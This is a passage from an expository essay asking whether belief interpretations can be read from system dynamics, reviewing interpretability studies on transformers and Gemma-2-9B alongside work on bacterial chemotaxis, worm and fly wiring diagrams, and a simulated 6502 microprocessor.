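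An observer may be able to calculate a belief from a network's activations even if the network makes no use of it. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, tested this with four-state sources that differed only in how clearly their symbols revealed the hidden state. When the symbols were clear, a linear map recovered the ideal beliefs from a trained transformer's activations with an R² of 0.925. But it did nearly as well with an untrained transformer, and slightly better with the last four symbols alone.

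Riechers and colleagues had found that random networks fail, which appears to contradict X's result. The difference probably comes from the sources used. In X's source, the last few symbols almost determine the belief, and even random weights preserve information about recent symbols. A source with a longer memory would be harder to fit this way.

X therefore added tests of the activations' dynamics and causal effect. One test sorted the activations into four groups, matched each group to a hidden state, and compared the frequencies of transitions between groups with the true transition probabilities between states. Another replaced the activations with the average activations for a chosen state to see whether the output moved towards the prediction for that state. All figures below are errors in nats, so lower is better.

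| Symbols | Transitions: trained | Transitions: untrained | Transitions: shuffled | Output: right state | Output: wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Less clear | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Unclear | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.0223 | 0.0228 |

With clear symbols, the groups follow one another in nearly the right way, but training contributed little to this. The middle row is the best evidence that the network learned something like four states, because training helped and replacing the activations had the intended effect. With unclear symbols, the four-state description fails, although the transformer still predicted almost as well as an ideal observer. It may be using smoothly varying beliefs that don't fall into four groups.

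Even with clear symbols, the last two groups predicted the next one slightly better than the last group alone did. The current group therefore lacks a little of the information that helps predict the next, and X doesn't claim that the grouping describes the whole computation.

Studies of larger models give similar warnings. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), researchers trained language models to imitate a Bayesian assistant that infers which flights a user prefers. They could read the assistant's prior, evidence and posterior from the models' middle layers, but say that this can't show whether the models' predictions depend on those beliefs. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied arithmetic and separated four claims that people often treat as one: that a concept can be read from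 the activations, that it has a particular shape there, that the shape belongs to this concept and not to a related one, and that the output depends on it. They could read nearly every concept from the activations, but the directions for different concepts overlapped substantially.

### From invented symbols to ordinary text

Nobody knows the hidden facts behind ordinary text, so there are no correct beliefs to compare a model's beliefs with. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) avoided this problem by adding a known hidden fact. Jerpelea had a language model write ordinary text while nudging its activations in one of eight unrelated directions, and the hidden fact was which direction was active. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring. Jerpelea then trained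 a new transformer on about 102 million tokens of this text, with no information about the nudging.

The first transformer's activations matched the ideal beliefs about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. The direction they indicated as most likely was correct 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer who knew the whole set-up. A second transformer, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same test. Most of the match therefore comes from recognising the eight directions, and only 0.08 of the R² reflects knowledge of the ring.

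Jerpelea checked this by looking only at the start of each document, before the direction first changed. Knowing the ring doesn't help there, and the two transformers did equally well. This comes closer than most of these experiments to testing an attributed model, because the advantage appeared only where the model of change should matter. The transformer's average activations for the eight directions also fitted a circle better in the true order than in any of the other 2,519 possible orders.

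Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched an existing language model, Gemma-2-9B, without first planting any belief structure in it, and found thirteen groups of features whose activity seemed to fill a triangle or a pyramid, as beliefs about three or four possibilities would. Because groups of features can form such a shape without representing a mixture of possibilities, Levinson tested whether position in the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. It did for five of the thirteen groups and for none of three random groups.

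Only one of the five also did well when Levinson pushed the activations towards a corner and checked whether the text changed to match. That group seemed to track whether the text was in the first, second or third person. It scored 0.419, only slightly above the 0.358 of a random group. Levinson does not consider the belief interpretation confirmed, and says that confirming it would require text whose hidden facts are known.

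### Why access has not brought a full explanation

A language model's file contains its whole transition rule, but Jack Lindsey (December 2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. His team at the AI company Anthropic is moving away from that aim, towards safety work that could bring results within 18 months. The team is having more success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors that rely on this translation, though the team doesn't yet trust them as a main defence. Nanda (2025) described a similar change of direction at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In one of his examples, adding to a model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

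The obstacle to applying the consistency test is finding a candidate interpretation to check, since an observer can already calculate every transition. Shai and colleagues could write theirs down in a few lines because they had designed the source of the training data. Nobody can write down the hidden facts behind all the text a language model was trained on. Also, without restrictions on the map, almost any algorithm can fit a network.

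### Bacteria that may be filtering

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in short runs separated by tumbles, which point it in a new direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractant is rising, and so drifts towards food. Biologists know the main parts of the mechanism. Receptors on the cell detect the attractant and control an enzyme that, when active, makes the cell more likely to tumble. A rising concentration reduces the enzyme's activity, and methylation, a slower chemical change to the receptors, then returns the activity to its usual level.

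Nakamura and Kobayashi (2021), in *Connection between the Bacterial Chemotactic Network and Optimal Filtering*, asked how a cell should process a noisy signal if all it needed to know was whether it was swimming up or down the gradient. Suppose L is the logarithm of the odds that it is swimming up, and the cell reverses direction at rate r. The best possible filter then has the form

rate of change of L = (a constant × the measured relative change in concentration) − r × (e^L − e^−L).

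The first term adds the new evidence, and the second pulls the odds back towards even because the cell may have turned round. Nakamura and Kobayashi showed that a standard model of the bacterium's chemistry is mathematically equivalent to this filter. Attractant corresponds to the evidence, methylation to the pull towards even odds, and the enzyme's activity to the probability that the cell is swimming down.

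The equivalence is between two sets of equations. The chemical model leaves out much of what happens in a real cell, and the equivalence doesn't show that any cell's activity equals the correct posterior. Nakamura and Kobayashi reproduced a response curve that others had measured, which supports the idea, but a different account of the same chemistry would give the same curve.

*Escherichia coli chemotaxis is information limited* (Mattingly, Kamino, Machta and Emonet, 2021) measured how fast cells climb a gradient and how much information their signalling pathway gathers. The cells had much less than the one bit needed to determine with certainty whether they were heading up the gradient, but climbed nearly as fast as that information allowed. *E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly and colleagues, 2024) found that the pathway captures only about a hundredth of the information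 available to an ideal sensor that registers every molecule reaching it.

So the cells seem to make good use of poor evidence. Whether that counts as optimal filtering depends on where the observer draws the boundary, as it did for the counter with a faulty wire. If the noisy receptors are outside the system, the processing after them may be close to the best filter for its inputs. If they are inside, the system loses most of the evidence in its inputs. The same input can also change its state in different, random ways, which makes an exact and non-trivial interpretation very unlikely. The tumbles are also partly random, so the bacterium can't meet Biehl and Virgo's definition of an agent.

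### Wiring diagrams of worms and flies

Neuroscientists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in 1986. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) maps about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million chemical synapses in the brain of one female fruit fly.

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect and at how many places, and researchers can often infer which chemical a synapse releases. It doesn't contain the transition rule, because it leaves out how strongly and how quickly each neuron responds, how connections change with experience, and most of the effects of hormones and other signals that spread beyond synapses. The fly map also lacks the electrical connections between neurons, which the worm's diagram includes.

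In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release signals outside their synapses. This matters because the consistency test depends on knowing which transitions are impossible, and the absence of a synapse between two neurons doesn't show that one can't affect the other.

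The fly offers a good candidate for a belief. Neurons that track its heading form a ring, with a patch of activity that moves round as the fly turns. In *Bayesian inference in ring attractor networks*, Kutschireiter, Basnak and colleagues (2023) proposed that the position of the patch represents the estimated heading and its height represents how certain the estimate is. In their simulations, a ring with suitable connection strengths performed almost as well as the best possible filter, even with constraints taken from the fly's wiring. The fly's circuit could therefore work this way. To test whether it does, someone would have to vary the quality of the evidence about heading in a living fly and check whether the height of the patch changes by the predicted amount.

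### A microprocessor under the neuroscientist's tools

Better data would help with worms and flies. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) tested whether it would be enough in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors found in early home computers and games consoles. They recorded every transistor while the chip ran three video games, then analysed the recordings as neuroscientists analyse brains.

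*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* applied neuroscience methods to a simulated chip running three video games. When transistors were disabled one at a time, the loss of some stopped only one game. Each of these carried out some small general operation that only that game needed, though a neuroscientist might have called one a "*Donkey Kong* transistor". The activity of a few transistors also varied with the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel, although they had no direct role in producing the picture. The methods found plenty of structure, but didn't recover the registers, arithmetic unit and instruction cycle that engineers use to explain the chip.

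The comparison shows that someone can have perfect recordings and a perfect simulation of a system and still miss the correct account of it. The engineers had their account before the chip existed, rather than finding it by studying the dynamics more closely. The comparison isn't entirely fair to neuroscience, because brains may be organised in ways that suit its methods better.

### Does fuller knowledge settle the interpretation?

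Knowing a system's dynamics better has not reliably led to a better account of its beliefs. The glider's laws are the simplest and best known, yet nobody has a convincing account of what it believes. The best measured matches come from small transformers. Levinson's results on Gemma-2-9B are far weaker than those of Shai and colleagues, even though Gemma is just as open to inspection as the transformers they trained. The important difference is that Shai and colleagues knew what the hidden facts were and what an ideal observer would believe about them.

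The exact consistency test does not refer to the real source of the inputs, but in practice researchers use that source to decide which interpretation to test. For example, Nakamura and Kobayashi supposed that a bacterium needs to know whether it is swimming up or down, and Kutschireiter and colleagues started from the fly's need to know its heading.

Knowing the dynamics is most useful for rejecting candidate interpretations. The dynamics show that a glider can't be learning about a fixed fact if every surrounding counts as possible, and that X's four-state description fails when the symbols are unclear. Piotrowski and colleagues also learned from the dynamics that a transformer can arrive at nearly correct beliefs without updating them one step at a time. Comparing its final activations with the ideal beliefs would not have revealed this.
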